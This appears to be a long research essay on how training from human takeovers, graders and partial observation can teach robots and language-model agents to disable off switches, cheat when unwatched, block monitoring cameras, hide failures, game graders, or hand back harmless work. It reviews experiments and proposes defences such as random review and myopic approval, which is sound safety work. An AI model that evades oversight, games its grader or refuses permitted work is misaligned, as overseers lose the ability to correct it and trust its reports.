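That decline isn't conclusive, since takeovers also fell during HIL-SERL's training, which had no penalty for them. Luo and colleagues' six-by-six grid is a cleaner test. There they used value iteration, which solves the same equation as Q-learning. The penalties were the only nonzero rewards, so the program could only have learned the route from them.

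RLIF's robots avoided takeovers by doing the task better, and the arm couldn't stop the operator from touching the 3D mouse. These experiments therefore don't show whether an off-policy learner would disable an off switch if it could. The warehouse grid suggests that it would. Suppose the route past the button loses the agent 4 extra points, and stepping onto the interruption square carries a 50 per cent chance of a penalty. Ignoring discounting, any penalty above 8 points then makes pressing the button the better choice for Q-learning too.

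The penalty has this effect only if it applies to an action the robot chose. RLIF applies it to the step before the takeover, which the robot did execute, so recording executed actions does not prevent the effect. If the software instead applied the penalty to the supervisor's action, Q-learning would lower the value of turning back at the gate and leave the value of going on unchanged. The robot would learn that the supervisor's correction was a mistake and would still head for the forecourt.

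A takeover can also act as a penalty even when the designer assigns it none. Pronovost and colleagues found this when their software treated a takeover as the end of all future reward. A designer who wants to keep a robot from learning to avoid interruptions therefore has to check the rewards and how the software records each takeover, as well as the algorithm.

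## When does the training teach a robot to escape notice instead of avoiding mistakes?

A robot receives a takeover penalty only if the supervisor notices a mistake and takes over. The robot can therefore lower its penalties without driving better if its mistakes happen where the supervisor is less likely to notice them.

### Three factors in one count

Leaving needless takeovers aside,

takeover rate = chance of a mistake × chance that the supervisor notices it × chance that the supervisor then acts

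Suppose a delivery robot on busy streets makes a mistake on 5 per cent of its journeys, and its supervisor notices 90 per cent of those mistakes. Another robot, on side streets, makes a mistake on 30 per cent of its journeys, but the supervisor notices only 10 per cent of them. If the supervisor takes over whenever they notice a mistake, the busy-street robot has a takeover on 4.5 per cent of journeys and the side-street robot on 3 per cent. With a penalty of −1 for each takeover, training favours the side-street robot, even though it makes mistakes six times as often. It makes uncorrected mistakes on 27 per cent of its journeys, compared with 0.5 per cent for the busy-street robot.

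Halving any of the three factors halves the penalty, so training tends to change whichever is easiest. When RLIF's arm learned to insert a peg, the operator was watching one robot at one table, and inserting the peg properly was probably the easiest way to reduce takeovers.

The third factor matters because a supervisor may notice a problem and not step in. Experienced operators sometimes wait to see whether a stuck robot will free itself, and in *MILE*'s formula a person lets a mistake pass if stepping in takes too much effort. *Q-OIL* found that people also tend to step in when progress stalls, so a robot that rolls steadily towards the wrong door may get further before anyone intervenes than one that hesitates in front of the right door.

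A robot can learn to escape notice without any notion of a supervisor, because it only has to learn that some actions in some places lead to fewer penalties.

### When carelessness pays

Suppose the delivery robot can drive carefully, with mistakes on 5 per cent of journeys, or carelessly, with mistakes on 30 per cent. Careful driving is slower and costs it 0.1 in reward for speed. A takeover costs 1. If n is the chance that the supervisor notices a mistake and takes over, careful driving is the better choice when

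(0.30 − 0.05) × n > 0.1

which means n has to be above 0.4. The table adds up the average cost of each choice, counting both lost speed and takeovers.

| Where the robot drives | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Busy street, 90% of mistakes noticed | 0.145 | 0.27 |
| Side street, 10% of mistakes noticed | 0.105 | 0.03 |

The robot does best by driving carefully on the busy street and carelessly on the side street. Four things have to be true for it to learn this.

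Training teaches a robot to escape notice only if the supervisor watches some situations more closely than others. If the supervisor noticed 10 per cent of mistakes everywhere, the robot would be careless everywhere because supervision was weak, not because it had learned to escape notice. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* notes that when every mistake has the same chance p of being missed, this only shrinks the average penalty from 1 to 1 − p. RIFT still learned to land when p was 0.99, but its spacecraft earned nothing for speed, so it gave up no reward by landing carefully. At the same average penalty of 0.01, the delivery robot would avoid only 0.0025 in takeover penalties by driving carefully, far less than the 0.1 it would lose.

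The robot also has to be able to sense or influence the supervisor's attention. Suppose the supervisor notices 90 per cent of mistakes on half the robot's journeys and 10 per cent on the other half. If the robot cannot tell which journeys are which, n averages 0.5 and it drives carefully on all of them. If it can tell, it drives carefully only on the half where most mistakes are noticed. If it can also choose its street, it gains 0.115 by switching from careful driving on the busy street to careless driving on the side street, so it would accept any detour that loses it less than that.

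A robot can learn to escape notice only if its exploration includes misbehaving while unwatched. This happens easily when the human's attention varies on its own, because an untrained robot makes mistakes everywhere and soon has records of some that brought no penalty. It is harder for the robot to discover that it can influence attention, because it might have to leave the camera's view and then cut a corner, and random exploration seldom produces both in that order.

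Finally, being careful must have some drawback for the robot. If it had none, the robot would drive carefully wherever n was above zero. It would still gain by moving to the side street, where its average penalty would fall from 0.045 to 0.005, but it would not make more mistakes there. The drawback can be difficulty rather than lost reward. If the proper way to do a task is hard to learn, a robot may first learn an easier behaviour that merely looks right.

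### Which conditions do present robots meet?

Attention certainly varies, because people's minds wander and one operator often watches many robots.

Robots seldom receive a direct signal of whether anyone is watching, but they receive many indirect ones. A delivery robot's cameras can distinguish a busy crossing from a quiet street. If its supervisor checks on it mainly at crossings, that may be enough for the robot to tell when it is likely being watched.

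A robot could plausibly learn to influence when its operator looks. According to Zhou and colleagues, remote operators either monitor the camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts. When they rely on alerts, the robot's software helps determine when they look, so a robot penalised for takeovers could reduce its penalties by raising fewer alerts. Zhou and colleagues want designers to learn how a robot's behaviour can "capture, sustain, or relinquish operator attention", so that a robot on a routine errand does not distract the operator from one doing something risky. A robot trained with a takeover penalty could learn the same behaviours and use them to avoid attention during a risky errand. Zhou and colleagues' eye-tracking study did not involve training a robot.

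Today's robots have had little chance to explore. The robot arm in RLIF practised for about 20 minutes while an operator watched closely. A fleet that kept learning on public streets for months would try far more behaviours, with people watching far less closely.

How much reward a robot loses by being careful depends on what it is rewarded for. RLIF has no reward for speed or success, so its robots lose little by being careful. GAINS deducts a little reward for every step, which keeps a robot from standing still but also makes hurrying worthwhile wherever nobody is watching. A delivery fleet that learned continually from takeovers and was rewarded for speed could meet all four conditions, though most of the laboratory robots described so far do not.

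### An agent that could see whether it was watched

Leike and colleagues tested the simplest version of the problem in 2017, in another of their gridworlds. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 50 for reaching the goal. It could take a shortcut across a yellow square. A supervisor was present in half the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent could see whether the supervisor was there. The agent lost 30 points for stepping on the square only when the supervisor was present. A separate score, hidden from the agent, included the 30-point penalty whether or not the supervisor was there.

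The shortcut would have to save more than 30 steps to be worth taking when the supervisor is present, but only one step when the supervisor is absent. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, earning high rewards but poor hidden scores.

Rainbow, an off-policy learner, had ignored the off switch in the same set of tests, but off-policy learning gave no protection here. The off switch changed the agent's actions, whereas the supervisor's absence changes the reward, and every reinforcement learner adapts to its reward.

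The experiment shows that standard algorithms will exploit a gap in supervision that they can detect. It provides little evidence about how often robots will find one, because the researchers set up nearly all the conditions themselves. The agent had a clear signal of the supervisor's presence, ample experience with the supervisor both present and absent, and an available shortcut. If the agent had been unable to tell whether the supervisor was present, the average penalty would have been 15 points, and it would have avoided the square unless the shortcut saved more than 15 steps.

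### Giving no signal when nobody is watching

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, tested a different kind of training in the same gridworld. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent pauses and asks a human "parent" to choose between two possible actions. Elsewhere, it records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent later compares two that begin in the same situation.

The policy trains directly on these choices. If it gives going straight a probability of 0.6 and bearing left 0.4, it predicts a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6 probability that the parent will prefer going straight. If the parent does prefer it, training raises that probability. An action that nobody judges is left out of the calculation, so it brings the policy neither a penalty nor approval. RLIF, by contrast, gives an unwatched mistake a 0, the highest reward it gives.

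Frye and Feige trained their agent on 50 queries with the supervisor present and a 10-point penalty for the yellow square. Then they removed the supervisor. In 100 repetitions, the agent never took the shortcut. It followed the best permitted route in 96 and ran into a wall in the other four, apparently because the grid looked different without the supervisor. The agent had previously learned to get through ordinary mazes quickly, so the parent's preferences had probably overcome a habit of taking the shortest path.

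This test was easier than the original because the agent never trained in the supervisor's absence, whereas Leike and colleagues' agents spent half their training unwatched and collected rewards throughout. The parent was also a program that judged perfectly. Frye and Feige's explanation still seems right. With no signal attached to the supervisor's leaving, the remaining risk is that the robot behaves oddly in a scene it does not recognise.

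Discarding the steps recorded while the supervisor's attention was low would do much the same for RLIF. Among watched mistakes, the two delivery robots no longer differ in their chance of being noticed. Dividing each robot's takeover rate by the share of its mistakes that are noticed gives 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 per cent and 3 / 0.1 = 30 per cent, their true mistake rates. But the speed reward on the discarded steps must be removed too, because a robot that still earns it while unwatched, with no chance of a penalty, has an incentive to be careless there.

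### Blocking the camera

In the absent-supervisor test, the agent could see whether anyone was watching but could not change it. *MONA* (2025) describes a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent can block the camera that monitors it. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole.

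If blocking the camera and moving the extra box takes 20 more steps, the agent loses 0.2 points and gains 1. But it gains that point only at the end, and blocking the camera earns nothing by itself. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the behaviour became more likely as the planning horizon grew.

The proposed remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), has the agent maximise only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that step. The overseer looks ahead and approves steps that lead towards delivering one box, so blocking the camera brings no approval and no immediate reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network agent from the original team's released data. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7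 per cent. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

Those results used an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath also tried approval from a trained network. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to cheat or do the task.

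Shortening the horizon makes it harder for robots to learn from takeovers. RLIF needs a long horizon to trace the penalty at the kerb back to the first move to the left, ten steps earlier. That lets the robot learn to avoid the kerb, but it also lets it learn to avoid the camera. With a horizon of one step, only the last action before the takeover is penalised, unless the supervisor also judges the earlier steps.

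### The hand in front of the object

The best-known case with human judges comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of it, which made a failed grasp look like a successful one.

The training method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. The software fits a reward function to many such choices, and the robot learns by reinforcement to maximise it. The people judging the hand saw it from only one angle, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out in a retelling, so they could look straight at the screen and still miss the failed grasp. Grasping an object is also harder than moving in front of it, so the robot learned the easier behaviour.

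OpenAI's researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They did not report how many training runs ended this way, and nobody was taking over control from the robot hand. Still, the case shows that a robot, at least in simulation, can learn to hide its failure from an attentive person.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happens

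Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a general theory. The evaluator sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Training then maximises the apparent value, which differs from the true value by the evaluator's errors:

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

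Suppose no policy both looks best and is best. The policy that looks best then has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so by the equation it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for evaluators who always see the same thing when the same thing happens. They call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They use "overjustification" for a policy that reduces underestimation but loses true value compared with the best policy.

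Suppose a clean delivery is worth 1 and one with a mistake is worth −1. A robot that drives carefully on the busy street makes a mistake in 5 per cent of deliveries, so its deliveries average 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the evaluator sees the whole drive. A robot that drives carelessly on the side street makes a mistake in 30 per cent of deliveries, so its deliveries average 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, but the evaluator sees only the parcel arriving. If the evaluator assumes that the unseen drive went well, they score each of these deliveries at 1, and training favours the side street. RLIF makes the same assumption by assigning 0 to every unwatched step.

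An evaluator who suspected mistakes on more than 5 per cent of side-street journeys would reverse that preference. But too much suspicion can lead to overjustification, in which the robot performs worse in order to be seen doing well. If the robot made mistakes on only 2 per cent of side-street journeys, a true value of 0.96, an evaluator who assumed 20 per cent would push it onto the busy street, where people can see it but it does worse.

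Lang and colleagues simulated a program that could hide the error messages from a failed software installation, and it began to do so at exactly the level of trust their theory predicted. They also tried correcting for the evaluator's limited view by giving the learner a correct model of what the evaluator could see and believed. The learner then found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had not, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the feedback lacked the information needed to identify the best policy. An evaluator who cannot tell two outcomes apart gives the same feedback whatever each is worth, so a better model of the evaluator cannot recover the difference.

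The evaluators in this theory compare finished runs and do not take over from the robot, so the theorem does not apply directly to interventions. It also assumes that the evaluators don't know how the robot usually behaves. If they knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. A supervisor who knows that the robot makes mistakes on 30 per cent of side-street journeys is much harder to mislead.

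### Has anyone measured this in robots?

No published robot study appears to have directly measured whether training on human takeovers teaches a robot to avoid its supervisor's attention. The argument that it could rests on the arithmetic above and on several closely related cases.

One example is a program playing the game Road Runner, which learned to die in a way its automatic Blocker did not recognise. The training included takeovers and a penalty, but the supervisor was a program, not a person, and it was supervising a game character, not a physical robot.

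The closest result on a physical robot comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from RLIF's, in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a network that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot succeeded. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
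|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's judgement | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Under Robometer, total failures fell from 89.2 to 82.5 per cent, but the share of failures that looked like successes rose from about 9 to 29 per cent. Robometer seemed reliable by the usual check, scoring a success above a failure 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

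*CriticHack* argues that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. At first most attempts failed visibly and scored low, so training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. In a second task, stacking cubes, the team used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the predicted arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

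A human supervisor who steps in when progress stalls might miss the same kind of failure, since opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. But Robometer is a program, and it missed this kind of failure throughout. The arm did not sense whether anyone was watching or do anything to affect whether they were.

The cars that froze and the lander that stayed off the ground are not examples of robots learning to escape notice. Their supervisors could see what they were doing and either had no objection or objected too late to teach them anything better. A frozen robot would make few deliveries whether or not anyone was watching, while one that had learned to escape notice would keep delivering and make more mistakes when unwatched.

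To test whether a robot is learning to escape notice or to avoid mistakes, researchers could randomly choose which journeys the supervisor watches and have another observer count the mistakes on every journey, without using those counts for training. If the robot could detect the supervisor's presence, and the gap in mistakes between unwatched and watched journeys widened as it trained, that would be direct evidence that it had learned to evade notice.

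### Checking at random and judging afterwards

Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which would give the agent a constant reason to behave as if someone were watching. But in their own experiment the supervisor was already present at random, and the agents cheated anyway because they could see when the supervisor was there. Random checks work only if the robot cannot detect them in time to change its behaviour.

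Reviewing recordings solves that problem, because the company can choose which journeys to review after they are over. On the side street, the supervisor catches 10 per cent of mistakes live. If reviewers then check a share r of the journeys without a takeover and penalise any mistake they find by 1, the average penalty per mistake becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × r

The delivery robot drives carefully once this exceeds 0.4, so reviewers would have to check more than a third of those journeys. A company that put one operator in charge of twenty robots to save labour may not want to use that labour to review recordings. Raising the penalty to 10 for mistakes found in review would mean checking only about one journey in thirty, but rare, heavy penalties make learning erratic and could bring back the excessive caution that makes robots freeze.

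Reviewers can also mark where the mistake began, which live supervisors often cannot do in time. Reviewers see only what the camera recorded, though. Watching the same clip again might not have shown that the hand only appeared to grasp the object, but a second camera that the robot could not block would have.

Reviewers also need to watch how the robot drove. If they checked only that the parcel arrived, they would approve the careless side-street journey. *MONA* warns against basing approval on results, because cheating returned in one of its other tests when approval depended on them.

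Leike and colleagues also mention penalising the agent for behaving differently when the supervisor is absent. The easier it is to tell from the agent's actions whether anyone is watching, the larger the penalty would be. A robot that was equally careless in both cases would avoid this penalty, so training would also need a penalty for mistakes that is strong enough to make the robot careful when watched.

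Known blind spots are easier to deal with. *CriticHack* re-rendered each recorded attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and had Robometer score that version, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures came to 10.8 per cent, and the arm opened the right drawer in 18.3 per cent of trials. The paper's rule also allows a check, before any training, of whether the failures the judge misses score better than the robot's typical attempt. A company could check human supervisors in much the same way, by showing them recordings with known mistakes and noting which ones they let pass.

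## What does this suggest for language-model agents?

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text. People can watch such an agent and step in, as they do with a delivery robot. Some of the robot results should apply to these agents too, but others depend on the robot being a machine that keeps moving and cannot read.

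### A refused permission

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow website. At turn 12 the agent wrongly concludes that nobody uses an old database table. At turn 20 it asks for permission to delete the table, and the developer refuses. The mistake began eight turns before the intervention, much as the delivery robot's drift began ten steps before the takeover at the kerb.

| With a robot | With a language-model agent | What the record contains |
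|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The developer cancels the run | When the person objected |
| Takeover with a correction | The developer rewrites the command or the code | A better action to copy |
| Blocked action | The developer refuses permission | The proposed command, but not what it would have done |
| No takeover | The developer approves the command, or the software approves it automatically | Approval, if anybody read the command |
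| Standing still | The agent refuses a harmless task or hands the work back | A run without interventions |

A penalty for the refusal would be even harder to assign to the right step than a penalty for a takeover. RLIF's learner passes the penalty back step by step, with less for earlier steps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning for language models typically gives a whole attempt a single score. If the designer subtracts 1 from that score because of the refusal, the penalty applies to all 20 turns, including the request for permission, which was the only thing that saved the table.

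The agent could then lower its penalties by checking who uses a table before proposing to delete it. It could also lower them by asking less often, or by telling the developer that the website is too risky to touch. That last response is the counterpart of the parked delivery robot, and it may be harder to recognise because a polite message handing back the work looks like good judgement, and sometimes is.

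### Where the comparison fails

A delivery robot keeps moving while its supervisor decides whether to intervene, but a language-model agent that needs permission to run a command waits for an answer. Even if the developer is slow to refuse, the refusal applies to that command and not to a later, possibly better one. This removes much of RLIF's timing problem, but only for commands that need permission. If the agent works unattended for an hour before the developer reads the result, the intervention comes very late.

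A written correction can also include a reason. A refusal to let an agent delete a table is consistent with many rules, from "keep this table" to "never delete anything". Adding "Finance still uses that table every December" rules out deleting that table but leaves the agent free to delete tables that really are unused. The reason makes the intervention more informative, in the sense used earlier for robots, but a training method that turns each refusal into −1 discards that reason.

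The agent's prior policy is also much stronger than most robots'. The model was trained on a great deal of code and advice about databases before any correction, so it may need only a hint to find the right rule. RIFT gained from a good prior policy in the same way, landing its spacecraft even when the takeovers contained little information about landing. But the language model's prior policy also includes refusing, apologising and asking someone else to decide. The model produces some of this behaviour from the start, whereas a robot has to find it by exploring.

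Finally, the agent can read about its supervision in its instructions, which may name the developer, describe the permission system or mention that another program checks the work. The delivery robot has to infer whether it is supervised from its surroundings, such as a busy crossing or a quiet street. A language model with this information could learn to behave differently when it expects no supervision, or to avoid being monitored.

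### Finishing what the student started

The nearest counterpart of HG-DAgger is in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025). A weaker model, the student, starts to fix a software bug. At a randomly chosen turn among the first 30, a stronger model, the expert, takes over and works to the end. The expert receives the whole history but isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it and wrote and tested a fix.

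The researchers keep a run only if the final code passes the tests. The student then trains to reproduce only the expert's turns, with its own earlier turns as context. HG-DAgger similarly excludes the steps that the robot drove from its training targets.

The motive is the same as with robots. Lauffer and colleagues converted the histories of student and expert runs into lists of numbers and measured how far apart the two groups were at each turn. The distance grew sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and kept rising after that, even though the students had already trained on the expert's runs. Full demonstrations therefore give the student little guidance on what to do at turn 30 of a run in which it has already gone wrong.

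The larger of the two students had 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the share of problems this student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each fix.

| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
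| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, also copying the student's own turns | 31.8% |
| The same mixture, keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Replacing about a third of the full demonstrations with corrected runs, while keeping the number of recordings nearly the same, raised the score from 36 to 40 per cent, or 20 more problems. This is a useful gain for a student of this size, but today's best agents are far stronger, so an expert may have less to correct.

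Copying the student's own turns removed nearly all the benefit. One possible reason is the rescue problem that HIL-SERL has with long takeovers. With the expert's help, 62.3 per cent of practice runs ended in a working fix, compared with 36 per cent when the student worked alone. Many of the successful runs must therefore contain openings that would have failed without the expert, and training on whole runs copies those openings too. This can't be the full explanation, because the larger student also got much worse when it trained on runs it had completed successfully alone. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter student did equally well either way.

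The repetitive runs show why it is risky to judge training data by results alone. In some runs, the student read the same file over and over, or issued an identical command three times in a row, but still produced code that passed the tests. Such runs made up less than 4 per cent of the larger student's data, but keeping them lowered its score by 3.6 percentage points. For the smaller student, tested on a different set of problems, keeping them lowered the score from 17 to 11 per cent, which was worse than no further training.

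Later takeovers seemed to help slightly more. With equal amounts of data, the larger student solved 31 per cent of problems when the expert had stepped in within the first seven turns and 32.6 per cent when it had stepped in after the sixteenth. That difference is eight problems and could easily be chance. Late takeovers did not appear to do the harm they did to Zhu and colleagues' simulated humanoid, perhaps because a bad edit to a program is easier to undo than a fall.

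The expert took over at random, so the timing contains no information about the student's mistakes. Penalising these takeovers would make no more sense than penalising the random ones in RLIF's experiments. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could supply the corrections instead. If those experts stepped in when they noticed an error, the method would be much closer to HG-DAgger. That would save expert effort but leave unnoticed errors uncorrected.

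### Labelling every turn

In DAgger, the expert has to give an answer in every situation. HG-DAgger removed this requirement because it was too much to ask of a human driver, and Li, Qiang and colleagues restored it for language models. In their method, either the student or a stronger teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training continues. The teacher also writes down what it would have done at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on all of these answers.

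Random switching made the steering feel sluggish to human drivers. This problem doesn't arise when a language model takes over between turns, because nothing moves while it writes.

On SWE-bench Verified, a student with 4 billion parameters scored 27.3 per cent and one with 8 billion scored 29.8 per cent. The best competing method was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts throughout and the teacher scores its choice of words. Students trained that way scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower. Reinforcement learning on test results alone also did worse than the new method. On 100 problems held back from the training collection, the lead over distillation was smaller, at 1 and 3 points, or one and three more problems solved.

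Li, Qiang and colleagues also tried having the student work up to some turn and the teacher finish. Lauffer and colleagues' method does this too, but Li, Qiang and colleagues added the teacher's answers for the student's turns. This beat copying full demonstrations and roughly matched distillation. The two teams used different models and surrounding software, so their scores don't show which method is better.

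A student model trained on an expert's corrections may also pick up the expert's other traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini largely to the model that had written its training examples. The behaviours were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. A company that trains an agent on a stronger model's corrections should therefore check the agent for the stronger model's faults, including faults that aren't visible in any of the corrections. Such faults could be harder to notice than the swerve the robot copied from an impatient supervisor, which people could see in the recordings.

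### The gridworlds as text

Leike and colleagues' gridworlds were the simplest tests of how earlier learning agents behaved when they could be interrupted or when their supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but didn't explain the goal, the rewards or what any square meant.

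In the test with the yellow square, all four models preferred the short route across it, whether or not the supervisor was there. The visible reward leaves out the 30-point penalty when the supervisor is absent, which is half the time, so a model that always takes the shortcut should average about 15 points more in visible reward than in hidden score. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 and 13.4, a gap of 14.7, and the other models' gaps were between 13.5 and 17.1.

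The original agents had learned to take the shortcut only when nobody was watching. These models had learned nothing about the square, so they took the shortcut more because they didn't know the rule than because of supervision.

The off-switch test shows how a score can mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the best possible, because it did not try to prevent the interruption. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. When the square shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

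Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the gridworlds. Training raised the visible reward, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. They argue that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding route early and settled on it before trying the safe one. Larger models, more precise credit for individual moves and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. An agent that starts with a strong policy can therefore get less experience of the alternatives. But the four training tasks didn't include the off switch, so this work doesn't show what happens when a language model is interrupted during training.

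It does include a small test of how much an explanation helps. In a boat-race task, the agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by moving back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.1, which rose to 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps. The Thinking version of the model scored 48.4 without being told, so stating the goal closed only a little over half of the gap between the two versions.

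### Learning from a one-bit warning

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes another set of gridworld tests. A model attempted a task three times and received a one-bit signal for each step that broke a hidden safety rule, with no reason or suggestion. It then wrote itself a set of rules based on what had happened and used them in the next three attempts. Gallego measured the result after three such rounds. The model's parameters never changed, so everything it had learned was in the written rules.

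In the off-switch task, the warning appeared when the agent stepped on the button that disabled the interruption. Without warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pressed the button, which is what reward alone favours according to the earlier calculation for a very similar grid. With warnings, it took the direct route and accepted the risk of interruption in all three repetitions. Its rules described the button as a hazard and the interruption square as safe.

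The warning in Gallego's experiment is nearly the reverse of a takeover penalty. The agent received it for preventing the interruption, not for being interrupted, and learned to leave the switch alone.

The other results were more mixed. Gemini 3 Flash seldom pressed the button with or without warnings, and its low scores suggest that it often failed to reach the goal. In the absent-supervisor task, Claude's median hidden score rose only from 17 to 25 out of a possible 41, while Gemini reached 41 in every repetition. Both models learned to avoid all the warnings in five written scenarios, including a database migration and a compliance review.

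Reflection without warnings could do harm, because an agent's lessons are only as good as the signal it draws them from. In the boat race, Claude went the right way round by default, with a hidden score of 20. When it reflected on its visible reward alone, it wrote itself rules that led it the wrong way, and its median score fell to −10.

Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all harmless steps drew spurious warnings, the average score across the five gridworlds fell by 15 per cent. The off-switch result didn't change, because only the button drew a warning every time. The absent-supervisor score fell from 41 to 17 once a fifth of harmless steps triggered warnings. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, the counterpart of an inattentive supervisor. These may well matter more, since a model can spot a false warning by comparing several attempts and seeing that it doesn't recur, but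 can't notice a warning that never came.

### Pleasing the grader

Training signals can come from a supervisor who intervenes, but for language models they usually come from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training leads a model to do what the grader rewards even when its developers or users want something else.

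Behaviour alone can't answer this when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If the first copy then favours completing the task over honesty more than the second does, beliefs about what the grader rewards are guiding the behaviour.

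The documents have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models assumed that the others would agree. A model that switched coding style after reading about the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each version had learned to please.

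They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
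|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later versions also sided more with the grader across 14 coding tests involving harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, so the shift was mostly towards the grader rather than towards believing documents in general.

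The early result calls for cautious interpretation because both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises considerably. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who was described as wanting it to be.

The effect may not be general. In December, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so both results can be right.

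None of these models trained on takeovers, but their objective resembles that of the robot in RLIF. Both the robot and a model that follows its grader do good work only if whoever judges them objects for the right reasons. The model, unlike the robot, can also form beliefs about the grader and act on them in situations where it has never been graded.

### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Nobody rewarded o3 for caring about its grader, and nobody would reward a coding agent for handing back work. Such habits can spread anyway if they tend to accompany reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow how common a trait is in a population under selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is over one round of training is proportional to

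average of (trait × reward) − (average of trait) × (average reward)

Suppose the coding agent makes ten attempts at a task. It hands the work back at once in two, the developer stops four, and four succeed. The only reward is −1 for each stopped attempt, so the average reward is −0.4. Let the trait be 1 when the agent hands back the work and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero, because the reward is 0 whenever the agent hands back the work, and the second term is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The difference is +0.08, so training makes handing back more common.

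A reward of 2 for finishing reverses this. The average reward becomes (4 × 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.4, and the difference is −0.08. Handing back now does worse than average, even though the developer stops just as many attempts and the penalty is the same.

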